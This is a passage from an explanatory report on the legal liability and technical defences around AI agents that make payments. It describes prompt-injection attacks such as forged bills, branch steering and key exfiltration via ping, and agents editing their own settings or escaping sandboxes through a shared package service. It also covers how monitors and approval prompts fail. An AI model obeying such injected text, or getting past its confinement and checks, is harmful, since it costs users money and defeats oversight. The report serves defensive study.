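Marino and Juels concede that the properties they rely on don't always hold. Some stablecoin issuers can freeze or confiscate tokens. If the pyramid scheme took payment in one of these stablecoins, the issuer could freeze the contract's balance, which would stop the agent from collecting the money but wouldn't by itself return it to the victims. If the scheme took ether, nobody could freeze the balance.

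An agent may need an exchange to turn its proceeds into dollars, and many exchanges check their customers' identities. Because the blockchain is public, investigators can sometimes trace the money to the exchange. But Marino and Juels say an agent could choose an exchange with lax checks, use services that mix different people's funds, or pay suppliers directly in stablecoins. They also point out that stablecoins remain popular with money launderers even though issuers can freeze them.

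Immutability has exceptions too. A developer can write an emergency exit into a smart contract. In 2016, after an attacker took tens of millions of dollars' worth of ether from an investment fund called The DAO, the Ethereum community undid the effects of the theft by changing the blockchain's history. Thousands of people had to agree to new software, which they wouldn't do to reverse one user's mistaken electricity payment.

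Card payments can often be reversed, as Marino and Juels write of payments in traditional finance generally. But a bank that has sent an instant transfer usually has to ask for the money back, and the recipient may have already withdrawn it. The banking system's main advantages here are that a bank has checked the recipient's identity and that the payer's own bank may owe a refund, whereas an owner who loses money from a cryptocurrency wallet usually has neither protection.

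Marino and Juels overstate when they call all three categories new. In the autonomy and anonymity categories, cryptocurrency considerably worsens problems that banks also have. Automaticity is more plausibly new, because no bank would hold a bounty for a crime and pay it to whoever committed it. But people can already publish contracts that do this without an agent. Marino and Juels reply that agents add scale, frequent errors and goals that nobody intended.

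That is plausible, but the paper offers little evidence that agents do this. It opens with the AIXBT theft, Alibaba's mining agent and Lobstar Wilde's mistake, none of which involved a harmful smart contract. These cases are better evidence that an owner can do very little once an agent has sent cryptocurrency to the wrong person. The paper values Lobstar Wilde's gift at $450,000, while other accounts put it at about $250,000, which is another reason to be cautious about estimates of losses in thinly traded tokens.

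### American law and borrowed cards

In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and its implementing rules, Regulation E, protect consumers from *unauthorised* transfers. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer initiates it without actual authority and the customer gets no benefit from it. Under the eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, the customer's share of the loss depends on how quickly they report it.

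| When the customer tells the bank | The most the customer can lose |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning about the loss or theft of a card, code or other means of access | $50 |
| Later than that | $500 |
| More than 60 days after the bank sent a statement showing an unauthorised transfer | No fixed limit on transfers after the 60 days that an earlier report would have prevented |

Customers keep this protection even if they were careless. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* explain that the usual limits on liability still apply to a customer who writes a PIN on a debit card. A contract can't take the protection away either. If a thief gets a password by tricking the customer, or by hacking a company the customer gave it to, transfers made with it are unauthorised. The same reasoning should protect someone whose agent leaks a bank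 password that a thief then uses.

Customers who willingly give someone else access have much less protection. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, a customer who gives a family member or co-worker both access and authority to make transfers is fully liable if that person exceeds the authority. For example, if a customer lends a cousin a debit card to buy groceries and the cousin also buys a television, the customer is liable for both purchases. The customer remains liable until they tell the bank that the cousin's transfers are no longer authorised.

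Sources disagree on whether an agent is like the cousin. A law-firm alert published by Mondaq describes the question as largely settled between a user and their bank. It says that anyone who gives credentials to a third party, human or AI, is responsible for what follows, unless they had told the bank to stop or the bank broke its own security procedures. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from a trade group of American retail banks, describes the question as open, especially where an attacker has compromised the agent.

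The alert is probably right about an agent's own mistakes. If the agent counts as someone the customer gave access to, the customer bears the loss even though the agent exceeded its authority. If the agent is only a tool, the customer bears the loss because the customer made the transfer.

A hijacking is harder to classify because a stranger caused the transfer. Under the CFPB's FAQs, a payment is unauthorised if a fraudster hacks into a customer's phone and uses the mobile wallet on it, even though the customer set up the wallet. A user whose agent followed an injected instruction could argue that their case is the same. The bank could reply that nobody broke into anything and that the agent used access the customer had freely given it. The CFPB's example doesn't settle the question because it was last updated in 2021, before anyone could give a chat model a bank login.

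A separate rule, Regulation Z, limits a credit card customer's loss to $50. But this limit doesn't apply if the person who used the card had "actual, implied, or apparent authority", which raises the same problem. Card networks voluntarily waive the $50 and offer chargebacks, which they fund from the fees that shops pay to accept cards.

The Consumer Bankers Association warns that an agent looking for lower fees might pay by a newer method, such as a stablecoin, that lacks these protections. This worry seems realistic. An agent that avoids the card network to save its owner 2% on a purchase also gives up the owner's right to dispute the payment, and the owner may not find out until something goes wrong.

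### Britain and the European Union

In the UK, a payment is authorised if the customer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank, such as by entering a PIN or using a fingerprint. According to Coyle, customers who approve a payment this way normally can't undo it, even if an AI system chose the goods and filled in the details. If a payment was unauthorised, the bank must refund it unless it can show that the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence, which depends heavily on the circumstances. Coyle cites decisions by the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms. If a customer gives someone unrestricted access to a card and PIN, payments that person makes may count as authorised, but the ombudsman often sides with customers when the pattern of payments suggests fraud.

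Since October 2024, British banks have also had to reimburse most people who make a bank transfer themselves because a fraudster tricked them. The sending and receiving banks split the cost. When the scheme began, it covered up to £85,000 per claim, and the bank could deduct up to £100. The scheme doesn't cover card or cryptocurrency payments.

This scheme assumes that the fraudster deceived a person. Coyle argues that if the fraudster deceives an agent instead, the payment may still be legally authorised, even though the customer exercised no judgement when it was made. The customer might then get nothing under either the rule on unauthorised payments, because the payment was authorised, or the reimbursement scheme, because nobody deceived the customer.

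Current EU law also makes banks refund unauthorised payments, while customers bear most losses from payments they were tricked into making. A new Payment Services Regulation will change some of this. According to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, the recipient's bank will have to freeze any payment it finds suspicious. The customer's bank will have to refund in full any payment that a fraudster "initiates or changes", because it will count as unauthorised. That wording fits a hijacked agent quite well, and also a dishonest relay that replaces an account number. However, the deal wasn't written with agents in mind, and a bank could still argue that the agent initiated the payment, rather than the fraudster.

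Customers will also get a refund if a fraudster manipulates them by posing as their bank. They have to report the fraud promptly to the bank and the police, and the bank can refuse if it proves they were grossly negligent, according to Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026). The Council of the EU adopted its position on the regulation on 29 October 2026, but by 19 November the Parliament had not yet adopted it. Most of the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, according to Mondaq, so customers can't rely on it before the autumn of 2028. It will cover some payments in certain crypto-assets but no other crypto payments, according to the law firm Linklaters.

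### Getting money from the developer

If the bank doesn't owe a refund, the user might seek compensation from the company that made the agent. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must implement by December 2026, makes producers of defective software liable without proof of fault. But Coyle notes that it excludes purely economic loss, such as money lost only because of a payment error. The UK's equivalent rules mostly cover physical goods. A British customer could complain that the service was poor, but the usual remedies are repair, repeat performance or a lower price, which do little to make up for lost savings.

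Americans could sue under ordinary negligence or product liability law. Participants in a Consumer Bankers Association symposium doubted that many would sue over small sums, because of the cost and because most online services' terms contain arbitration clauses that prevent customers from suing as a group. They also didn't expect users to get much protection from contracts, since users rarely read the terms and can't negotiate them.

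One payment may involve several companies, including the AI developer, the app, the wallet provider, the bank and the shop. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) warns that each may describe itself as only a technical intermediary, so that every contract leaves the loss to somebody else. However, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects British companies licensed to initiate payments from customers' bank accounts to remain responsible for what their AI systems do.

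The hardest cases are those where the agent stays within a broad permission but does something its owner didn't expect. Ashfords gives the example of an agent that misreads an update and pays a genuine invoice twice. Few users would trust an agent with money if they had to bear every such loss. But if providers had to bear them all, they might not offer the service, and some users would claim refunds for purchases they simply regretted.

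American law requires the bank to prove that a disputed payment was authorised, but the developer usually holds the agent's logs. Ashfords recommends that providers keep a clear record of what the user asked for, what the agent relied on and why it did or didn't ask for confirmation. These records would also be worth stealing, because they would reveal a lot about a user's spending.

### What regulators and banks have said

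Regulators have acknowledged the problem but have mostly left the rules as they are. In March 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority confirmed that existing consumer law applies when an agent makes the transaction, according to The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*. The same month, the Financial Conduct Authority named agentic payments as a policy question in its formal priorities for the first time, when NatWest and Lloyds were already testing agents (Payment Expert, 2026). In July the Treasury asked whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments needed updating for agents. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that there was no guidance on who would be responsible if an agent ordered too much, paid the wrong merchant or misread an instruction.

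In January 2026, the Consumer Bankers Association wrote that US federal regulators had issued no guidance specific to payments by AI agents and showed no sign of doing so soon. It suggested the industry could write its own rules, as the card networks did. The association represents banks, which would rather share these losses with AI developers than bear them alone, but its account of the legal gaps matches what lawyers in Britain have found.

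In June, Representative Bill Foster asked whether the law was ready for payments that go wrong because of an agent's actions, according to the Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026). An amendment submitted that month to the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would extend the law on unauthorised transfers to "fraudulently induced" ones. If it became law, an agent's owner would still have to show that fooling the agent counts as inducing the transfer.

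American Express did not wait for lawmakers to act before launching, in April 2026, what The Payments Association describes as the first protection from a card scheme for purchases made by agents.

### The 84-euro bill, twice

In the electricity example, the forged order sends 2,916 euros to a stranger, and the forged bill sends the expected 84 euros to the wrong account. The table shows who would probably bear each loss. For countries outside the eurozone, it assumes the equivalent sums in local currency.

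| How the agent paid | Forged order, 2,916 euros | Forged bill, 84 euros |
|---|---|---|
| US bank account | Disputed: the bank bears nearly all of it if the transfer was unauthorised, and the user bears all of it if the agent merely exceeded its authority | The user |
| EU bank account, current rules | The bank, if the user can show that they never consented | The user |
| EU bank account, new regulation | Probably the bank | Probably the user, because the fraudster didn't pose as a bank |
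| UK bank account | Unclear | Unclear, though a user who paid by hand could claim under the reimbursement scheme |
| Credit card | Probably the issuer or the merchant, if the card company accepts that the user didn't authorise it | Possibly the merchant, through a chargeback |
| Cryptocurrency | The user | The user |

After the forged order, the user has a good case that they didn't authorize the transfer. They asked for one payment to an electricity company, and the agent's log would show that a stranger's email led to the transfer. If the bank accepted this argument, an American who reported the transfer promptly would lose at most $50. The bank's best reply is that the user had given the agent permission to send money from the account, and nobody had told the bank about any limits on that permission.

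That argument doesn't work for the forged bill, because the user did ask the agent to pay it and left the account number to the agent. The user still owes the electricity company 84 euros, so the month's electricity costs 168 euros. In Britain, the user may be worse off than if they had paid the forged bill by hand, since the reimbursement scheme covers customers who are tricked into paying but may not apply when an agent paid for them. The difference might not matter for 84 euros, because a bank that deducted the full £100 would refund nothing either way.

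A bank could catch the forged bill before any money leaves the account. Since October 2025, banks in the eurozone have had to check whether the name on a transfer matches the holder of the receiving account and warn the payer if it doesn't. The forged bill has the electricity company's name and the attacker's account number, so the check should produce a warning. People making the payment themselves would see the warning and might phone the company. If the agent receives the warning and pays anyway, the user may never learn of it, and the bank can point out that it gave a warning.

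## Can the software around the model block a hijacked action?

Nobody can guarantee that a model will ignore every planted instruction, so some security researchers assume that it will sometimes obey one. In their designs, the model only proposes actions, and ordinary software approves or blocks them. To protect a bank account, that software has to distinguish payments the user wanted from payments a stranger arranged, but it usually can't detect whether the email that prompted a payment is deceptive.

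### The model as an untrusted program

Before a program can open a file, the operating system checks whether the program has permission. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that developers should treat an agent's model the same way. A *reference monitor*, software outside the model, would check every tool call against a written policy and block any call the policy forbids. The check would be the same whether an injection, a mistake or a misaligned goal had led to the call.

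The paper proposes three mechanisms:

- *Separating instructions from data* would stop the model from treating text in a web page or an email as an order. The paper conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model itself to do this.
- *Least privilege* gives the agent only the permissions its present task needs. An agent that is summarising an inbox would have no payment tool.
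- *Information flow control* labels each piece of data with its origin, keeps the label as the data moves, and checks it before the data goes anywhere sensitive. Least privilege might let an agent read the user's balance, while information flow control would stop it from emailing the balance to a stranger.

To support its argument, the paper examines eleven attacks on real products and lists the security principles that each one violated.

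| Principle | Attacks that violated it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | 11 | OpenAI's Operator copied personal details from a signed-in site to an attacker's page |
| Least privilege | 6 | The coding agent Devin used a testing tool to put its whole file system online |
| Checking every request | 3 | An encoded script in an uploaded file got past DeepSeek's filter and stole a login token |
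| Protecting the safeguards from tampering | 2 | The coding agent Amp edited its own settings so that it could run an attacker's commands |
| Allowing for human error | 2 | An agent pasted a malicious command from a web page into a terminal |

The counts are approximate, since the written case studies link two of the attacks to more principles than the table does. They also don't show how many attacks each mechanism would have stopped, and the paper says only that the three together would eliminate a large fraction once researchers have solved several open problems. Ten of the eleven cases come from Rehberger's blog, and none involved a payment. Most were thefts of data, which probably explains why information flow comes first.

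A permission can easily be too broad. For example, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but it could run `ping`, which checks whether another computer responds, without asking. An injection made the agent read a secret key and include it in the address it pinged. Looking up that address sent the key to the attacker.

Least privilege is harder to apply to agents than to phone apps. An app does a fixed job, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance. An agent's job changes with every request, so somebody has to turn each request into precise rules. A language model could write the rules, but nothing guarantees that they would match what the user meant.

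Critics also object that capable agents will escape any confinement. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had been running in separate sandboxes with restricted network access, but they used a shared service for downloading software packages to message one another and reach the open internet. The paper attributes this failure to incomplete confinement, because nothing checked the requests that the package service made for the agents. That diagnosis is fair, but such a gap is much easier to find after an attack than before one. Atlas used a similar gap when it placed Zenity's order through Amazon's own assistant.

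### A plan that strangers can't edit

CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025, uses two language models. A *privileged* model plans the tool calls without reading anything a stranger could have written, and a *quarantined* model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) explains that Willison proposed this split in 2023 and that CaMeL adds data labels and policies that check them.

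If a user asks for this month's electricity bill of 84 euros to be paid, the privileged model might write this plan:

```
bill = search_inbox("electricity bill")
account = ask_quarantined_model("Find the account number", bill)
send_money(account, 84)
```

CaMeL then carries it out in these steps:

1. An interpreter, which is an ordinary program, runs the first line. It searches the inbox and labels the result as untrusted.
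2. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an account number.
3. The interpreter stores the number with labels that record where it came from and who may read it. The privileged model never sees the email.
4. Before the payment, the interpreter runs a policy for that tool. The policy is a short function that looks at the recipient, the amount and their labels, and either allows or denies the call.
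5. If the policy allows the call, the interpreter sends the money.

The forged order is to send 2,916 euros to a stranger. Only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't call the payment tool or add a line to the plan. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that an injection can't add a call to a fixed plan and can only make an answer wrong. The plan contains one payment of 84 euros, so the larger transfer never happens.

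A wrong answer can still cost the user 84 euros. The forged bill contains the attacker's account number, the quarantined model correctly copies it out, and the plan sends the payment to that account. The loss is limited to 84 euros only because the user stated the amount, which let the privileged model write it into the plan.

A policy can prevent this. One example rule in *CaMeLoT* forbids a payment if untrusted data has influenced the recipient or the amount. That rule would block payment of the forged bill, but also of the real one, because both account numbers come from an email. The label records where a number came from, not whether it is correct. Checking the number against last month's payment would let the real bill through, but it wouldn't help with a first payment, and it would raise a false alarm if the electricity company had really changed banks.

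### How many tasks does the protection cost?

Tallam and Miller (2025) report in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, the benchmark with the simulated bank. Developers of two rival systems later tested CaMeL themselves. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested it in all four of the benchmark's settings. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, tested it only in the bank setting, but with its policy checks both off and on.

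| Test of CaMeL | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw*, all settings | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 (30%) |
| Garby and colleagues, GPT-5.2, checks off | 1 of 240 | 32 of 48 (67%) |
| Garby and colleagues, GPT-5.2, checks on | 0 of 231 | 18 of 48 (38%) |
| Garby and colleagues, MiMo-v2.5, checks off | 4 of 382 | 34 of 48 (71%) |
| Garby and colleagues, MiMo-v2.5, checks on | 0 of 357 | 18 of 48 (38%) |

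Rivals' figures don't refute the 67%, because rivals have little reason to get the best out of CaMeL, and they used different models and adapted the software. But comparing their runs with the checks off and on is informative, because everything else stayed the same. Turning the checks on cut the number of completed runs from 66 to 36. The exact size of the drop is uncertain, since the 48 runs were three attempts at each of 16 tasks.

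The checks hardly seem worth their drawbacks in this test, as they prevented only five successful attacks, partly because fixing the plan in advance had already defeated most of the others. Garby and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's 144 banking cases into two groups. In 97 of them, the attack requires a tool call that the plan would never contain, such as a transfer when the user only asked for a summary of recent transactions. In the other 47, the plan already contains a call that the attacker could misuse. Paying a bill from an email belongs to this more dangerous group, and an attacker who knew the user's task could write a more convincing forgery than AgentDojo's generic injections.

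Fixing the plan in advance doesn't help if the plan lets untrusted text choose the agent's actions. One banking task tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. With the checks off, CaMeL's privileged model twice wrote a plan that would carry out any instructions in the file, tool by tool, which gave control of the agent to an attacker who controlled the file.

Garby and colleagues' own agent, Randori, keeps its checks on but lets the plan *endorse* particular data, or declare in advance that it may be used in a sensitive call. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of the 48 runs. Across three models, it let through two of 1,296 attacks, both on a task where the agent had to read a text file and make the payment it described. As in the forged bill example, the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request. Removing the ability to endorse data blocked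 the attack but also made the genuine task impossible. Garby and colleagues say that an attack of this kind also succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation, and that CaMeL's developers considered it out of scope.

Nikolaou and colleagues catch some failures in CaMeL's plans earlier, using software that examines every path through the plan before any tool runs. If a path breaks a rule, for example by reaching a payment without an approval step, the software returns that path to the privileged model, which rewrites the plan. The user no longer has to wait for a long job to fail at its last step. The method treats loops cautiously, so it may reject some safe plans, and it doesn't change which payments CaMeL can recognise as false.

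CaMeL also takes longer, since two models do the work of one. Tallam and Miller estimate that a job in which the quarantined model reads ten emails could take more than ten seconds. That delay would annoy someone chatting with a support agent but would hardly matter for paying a monthly bill.

### When the plan has to click

AgentDojo's tools have clear names, so a policy can treat `send_money` differently from `search_inbox`. But an agent that banks or shops through an ordinary website acts mostly by clicking. A click might close a window, log in or buy something, and a policy can't distinguish these actions by the click's position alone.

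Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted CaMeL to agents of this kind. The privileged model still has to write the whole plan before anything appears on the screen, so the plan includes a branch for each situation the model can foresee, such as a cookie notice or a login page. An average plan had about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 in AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the system kept at most 57% of the performance of the leading models. The researchers left out CaMeL's data policies because they thought these would rarely work for clicks.

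An attacker can't add a branch to the plan but can influence which branch the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this *branch steering*. In one of their attacks, an advertisement contains a fake cookie notice. The plan says to close cookie notices, so the agent clicks on the advertisement and lands on the attacker's website. The researchers tried checking the screenshot against the page's code and asking an independent model for a second opinion, then built attacks that defeat each check. They expect any defence against branch steering to work only some of the time.

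Errors in the interpreter can also leak information. Suppose a plan sets a note to "rich" and changes it to "not rich" only if the user's balance is low. If the balance is high, the change never runs. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL then leaves the note without a secrecy label, although anyone who reads it learns that the balance is high. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents, confirms that its own version has the same flaw. An attacker who can't write the plan would have to wait for one that contains such a branch, so this is less of a concern for a payment agent than a false account number.

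### What does the user see before approving?

If software can't determine whether a payment is correct, it can require the user to confirm it. This helps only if the confirmation message shows what distinguishes the wrong payment from the right one. "Pay 84 euros to your electricity company?" would look the same for a forged bill as for a real one. A more useful message would add that the user has never paid this account before.

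The user should be able to spot the forged order easily if the software fills in the approval prompt from the actual tool call. If the model writes the description, a hijacked model can describe the transfer as a payment for the electricity bill.

Most of the evidence on approval prompts comes from coding agents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review were a factor in 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed too little information, such as the name of a script but not what the script would do. Some cases involved both.

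Even a clear permission prompt fails if people approve it out of habit. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

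On these figures, confirmation would add little protection. If 0.2% of injections get past the model and the user stops 13.6% of the resulting actions, about 0.17% of injections still succeed. But the testers were working on someone else's code with nothing of their own at stake, and most people look harder at a request to spend their savings. Anthropic also found that Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests for single actions but reject 39% of the plans it presents. People evidently don't approve everything out of habit, so they may pay more attention to a rare prompt about money than to frequent prompts about files.

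In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people reviewing code written by AI agents in real projects. The share of reviews ending in approval rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's record to 36.8% in the second. Comments per review fell by 22% between the earliest tenth of reviews and the latest. Better code could justify the extra approvals, and the study didn't measure code quality directly. But approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient towards all code. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, likewise warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue, not growing trust. It adds that agents are built to look for another route when the user refuses a request, so one refusal may lead to several more prompts.

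A user can also approve a series of requests that each seem reasonable but add up to something they would have refused. For example, ten payments of 84 euros may each look like a bill. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes an approval screen that links each request to the agent's earlier steps and shows their combined consequences.

It makes sense to ask users for approval rarely, and only for actions that matter. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* considers the attack in which Operator carried personal details from one website to another, and rejects asking the user to confirm every page the agent opens, because most users wouldn't have the patience or the expertise. Tallam and Miller suggest letting agents read harmless data freely, asking for a light confirmation when untrusted data affects a change within the user's own files, and requiring multi-factor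 approval for wire transfers and other actions that are hard to reverse.

Anthropic has gone further and replaced most prompts with a classifier that reviews each action before it runs. In its study, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers. Anthropic was promoting its own product, but a gap between 89% and 13.6% is hard to explain by bias alone. In a separate test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models with the classifier on. Only 0.09% succeeded with it off, so the test is limited evidence that the classifier works.

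The classifier is another model that an attacker may also be able to fool, so it isn't a reference monitor of the kind described above. Anthropic says the classifier doesn't eliminate risk, and still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to working systems.

### Restrictions in commercial products

Companies have also tried to keep agents away from money. In 2025, OpenAI trained Operator and its successor, ChatGPT agent, to refuse bank transfers, and its agents paused on some financial sites unless the user was watching. Its Atlas browser had a logged-out mode that kept the agent from using the user's signed-in accounts. Anthropic blocked its Claude extension for Chrome from financial websites when it began testing the extension that August. Some of these restrictions would work better than others against a hijacked model.

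| Restriction | What enforces it | Effect on a hijacked model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing bank transfers | The model's training | May fail, because the injection works on the same model |
| Pausing unless the user watches | Software and the user's attention | Works if the user notices the wrong action in time |
| Logged-out browsing | The lack of a session cookie | Keeps the agent out of accounts that need a login |
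| Blocking financial websites | Software that checks the site | Protects the bank's website, but perhaps not a shop with a saved card |
| Leaving out any function for transfers | The connection itself | Prevents transfers, but the agent can still leak what it reads |

By November 2026, several of these restrictions had changed or were about to disappear. OpenAI had announced that it would discontinue Atlas, including its logged-out mode. ChatGPT Wallet let an agent make purchases that the user approved, but ChatGPT's bank connection still couldn't move money. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that its automated check would replace approval of each action by default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

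It is less clear whether Anthropic's block on financial websites and OpenAI's refusal of bank transfers still apply as they did in 2025. Users don't have to rely on either safeguard if they sign out of the bank before starting a browser agent and the browser can't fill in the password again.

### Monitors that can stop a session

A monitor can also watch the agent while it works. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a page of its developer documentation, describes a system that reviews a model's reasoning and actions and can stop the conversation if something looks wrong. The system doesn't delay each action for review, so a payment may already have gone through by the time the monitor raises a concern, and stopping the conversation doesn't undo the payment.

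Coverage also depends on how a developer connects to the model. For some requests, the system only sends an alert, and only if the developer has set one up. It doesn't cover OpenAI's Chat Completions interface. OpenAI tells developers to keep requiring human approval for consequential actions and not to retry a blocked task automatically.

If the forged order's single payment of 2,916 euros went by instant transfer, a monitor would probably be too late to stop it. If the attacker instead took the money in 36 payments of 81 euros, a monitor that stopped the agent after the third payment would save the user 2,673 euros.

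## How far can limits on payments contain the loss?

If a hijacked agent gets past its model's training, the policy checks and the monitor, it can send whatever the account allows. If the bank refuses all payments above a certain sum, that limit applies whether the agent is working correctly, mistaken or hijacked, so it contains the loss even if nobody recognises the attack.

### Limits outside the agent

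| Limit | Who enforces it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A separate account with a small balance | The bank | The agent loses the whole balance, or more if the account has an overdraft or refills itself |
| A single-use card number | The card issuer | The one purchase it allows is the wrong one |
| A daily cap | The bank, card issuer or wallet | The agent loses the capped sum every day until somebody notices |
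| A list of approved payees | The bank or wallet | The agent overpays an approved payee or buys the wrong thing from it |
| A delay before each payment | The bank or a smart contract | Nobody looks during the delay |
| A second signature | The bank or a multi-signature wallet | The second signer approves without checking |

A *multi-signature wallet* makes a payment only after it has been signed with several private keys, such as two out of three. If the agent holds one key and its owner holds the others, a hijacked agent can propose a payment but can't complete it. Some designs give the second key to another agent. Mao and colleagues warn that one attack could fool both agents if they run on the same model.

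In a *smart-contract wallet*, a program on the blockchain holds the money. The agent's key only lets it request payments, which the program first checks against rules such as a cap on each transaction or a waiting period. An attacker who takes over the agent's computer, or even copies its key, is still bound by the same rules. With an ordinary wallet, the same attacker could take all the money in it. Changing a rule, however, requires a blockchain transaction, which takes time and carries a fee, according to Mao and colleagues.

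All these limits fail if the agent can change them. Suppose a browser agent is signed in to a bank that lets customers raise their daily cap on the settings page. A hijacked agent could raise the cap and then pay. It could also move savings into the small account it is supposed to spend from, if one login covers both accounts. To prevent this, the bank would have to require confirmation on a device the agent doesn't control before changing a limit or refilling the account.

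### Fifty euros a day

The user in the electricity example has 3,000 euros in the bank. If the balance is *B*, the bank caps the agent's payments at *c* euros a day, and the user notices after *d* days, the most the user can lose is

min(*B*, *c* × *d*)

If payments have no cap, a single forged order could take an entire balance of 3,000 euros. A cap of 50 euros a day would limit the loss to 150 euros, or 5% of the balance, if the fraud is discovered after three days.

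A daily cap of 50 euros only slows the loss, since a thief could still take the full 3,000 euros in 60 days. If the cap resets at midnight, the thief could take 200 euros within 72 hours, because that period can include parts of four calendar days. A fixed total limits the whole loss. If the agent has a separate account holding 150 euros and nobody refills it, the loss stops at 150 euros even if the user doesn't check for a year.

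Personal caps do much less against an attack on many people at once. An attack that works on 10,000 such users would take 500,000 euros a day, or 1.5 million before they notice on the third day, and no victim's bank statement would show a fraudulent payment larger than 50 euros. At a success rate of 0.2%, the attacker would need to reach about five million inboxes to hijack 10,000 agents, but sending email is cheap.

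Someone who can see many accounts has to limit the total paid across them. For example, a bank could stop any newly opened account from receiving more than 20,000 euros a day from agents. The attacker would then need 25 such accounts to collect 500,000 euros in a day. This makes the theft harder to organise, but it would also delay payments to a new shop whose sales to agents exceeded the limit.

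### What AP2 asks people to sign

A *payment mandate* is a signed record of what the user has authorised an agent to buy, from whom and up to what amount. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for such records, in September 2025. Its development has since moved to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that writes standards for secure login.

A digital signature is a number that software computes from a document and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and the check fails if even one character of the document has changed.

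AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses two documents. The *checkout mandate* covers the goods, and the merchant checks it. The *payment mandate* covers the money, and the user's wallet and the merchant's payment processor check it, as does the card network if it takes part. If the user is present, they see the final purchase and approve both documents. If the user wants the agent to buy something later, the process has more steps:

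1. The agent drafts *open* mandates, which contain conditions such as permitted merchants, acceptable items, a maximum price and an expiry time. They also name the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use them.
2. A *trusted surface*, a screen that runs on ordinary code with no language model involved, shows the conditions to the user. The user approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the software signs them.
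3. The agent finds something to buy, and the merchant signs the contents of the cart.
4. The agent signs *closed* mandates for this particular cart with its own key.
5. The wallet checks the signatures and conditions on the payment, then issues a token that can pay for this cart.
6. The merchant checks that the agent has authorisation for the cart, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to it.

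The wallet doesn't need information about what the user bought. A hash, a short code computed from the cart, links the two mandates so that somebody can match them in a dispute. The user's bank can also receive the payment mandate, but AP2 doesn't require this, so some banks may not know what their customers agreed to.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* also defines conditions for recurring payments. For the electricity bill, a user could sign a mandate that allows one card payment a month to the electricity company, of up to 90 euros. The forged order for 2,916 euros would fail because it has the wrong payee and exceeds the limit. The forged bill would fail if it directed the payment to a different payee. But the agent drafts the list of payees, so if it copied the attacker's details from the forged bill and the user approved them, the mandate would authorise the theft.

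Limits are weaker against reuse of an approval. Suppose a user approves one pair of shoes for up to $100, and a compromised agent signs ten purchases at ten shops under that approval. Each shop sees a valid mandate. AP2 requires the agent's software to prevent this. It allows wallets, networks and payment processors to reject overlapping purchases but doesn't require them to. A wallet that doesn't check for overlaps would rely on the agent to enforce a limit meant to restrain that agent.

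### A valid signature on a corrupted choice

AP2's documentation assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so AP2 treats every agent as a potential attacker. Its conditions are meant to limit the damage from a bad choice. A valid signature shows that the agent had authority to make the purchase, but not why the agent chose it.

Suppose an agent buys running shoes for $140 although a suitable pair costs $90. It may have compared reviews and found the more expensive pair better, or the shop may have falsely claimed that the cheaper pair was discontinued. The cart, price and payee are the same either way. A signature check uses only the document, the signature and the public key, so it gives the same result in both cases. A user who was present might also approve the $140 pair, since the screen would show its real price but not the false claim about the other pair.

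In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) tested this on an AP2 shopping agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They asked it for outdoor basketball shoes and hid an instruction in one product's description. The agent ranked that product first in all ten attempts, and in six of them the ranking clearly contradicted the user's request. Without the instruction, it never favoured an irrelevant product. In a separate test, a dishonest user got the agent to expose somebody else's data in two of ten attempts. The mandates stayed valid throughout. Ten attempts at one task with one model can't give a reliable success rate, but they show that the attack is possible.

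Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, ran a larger test on AP2's unmodified sample software. They put three kinds of text in product descriptions:

| Text in the description | Model | Success rate |
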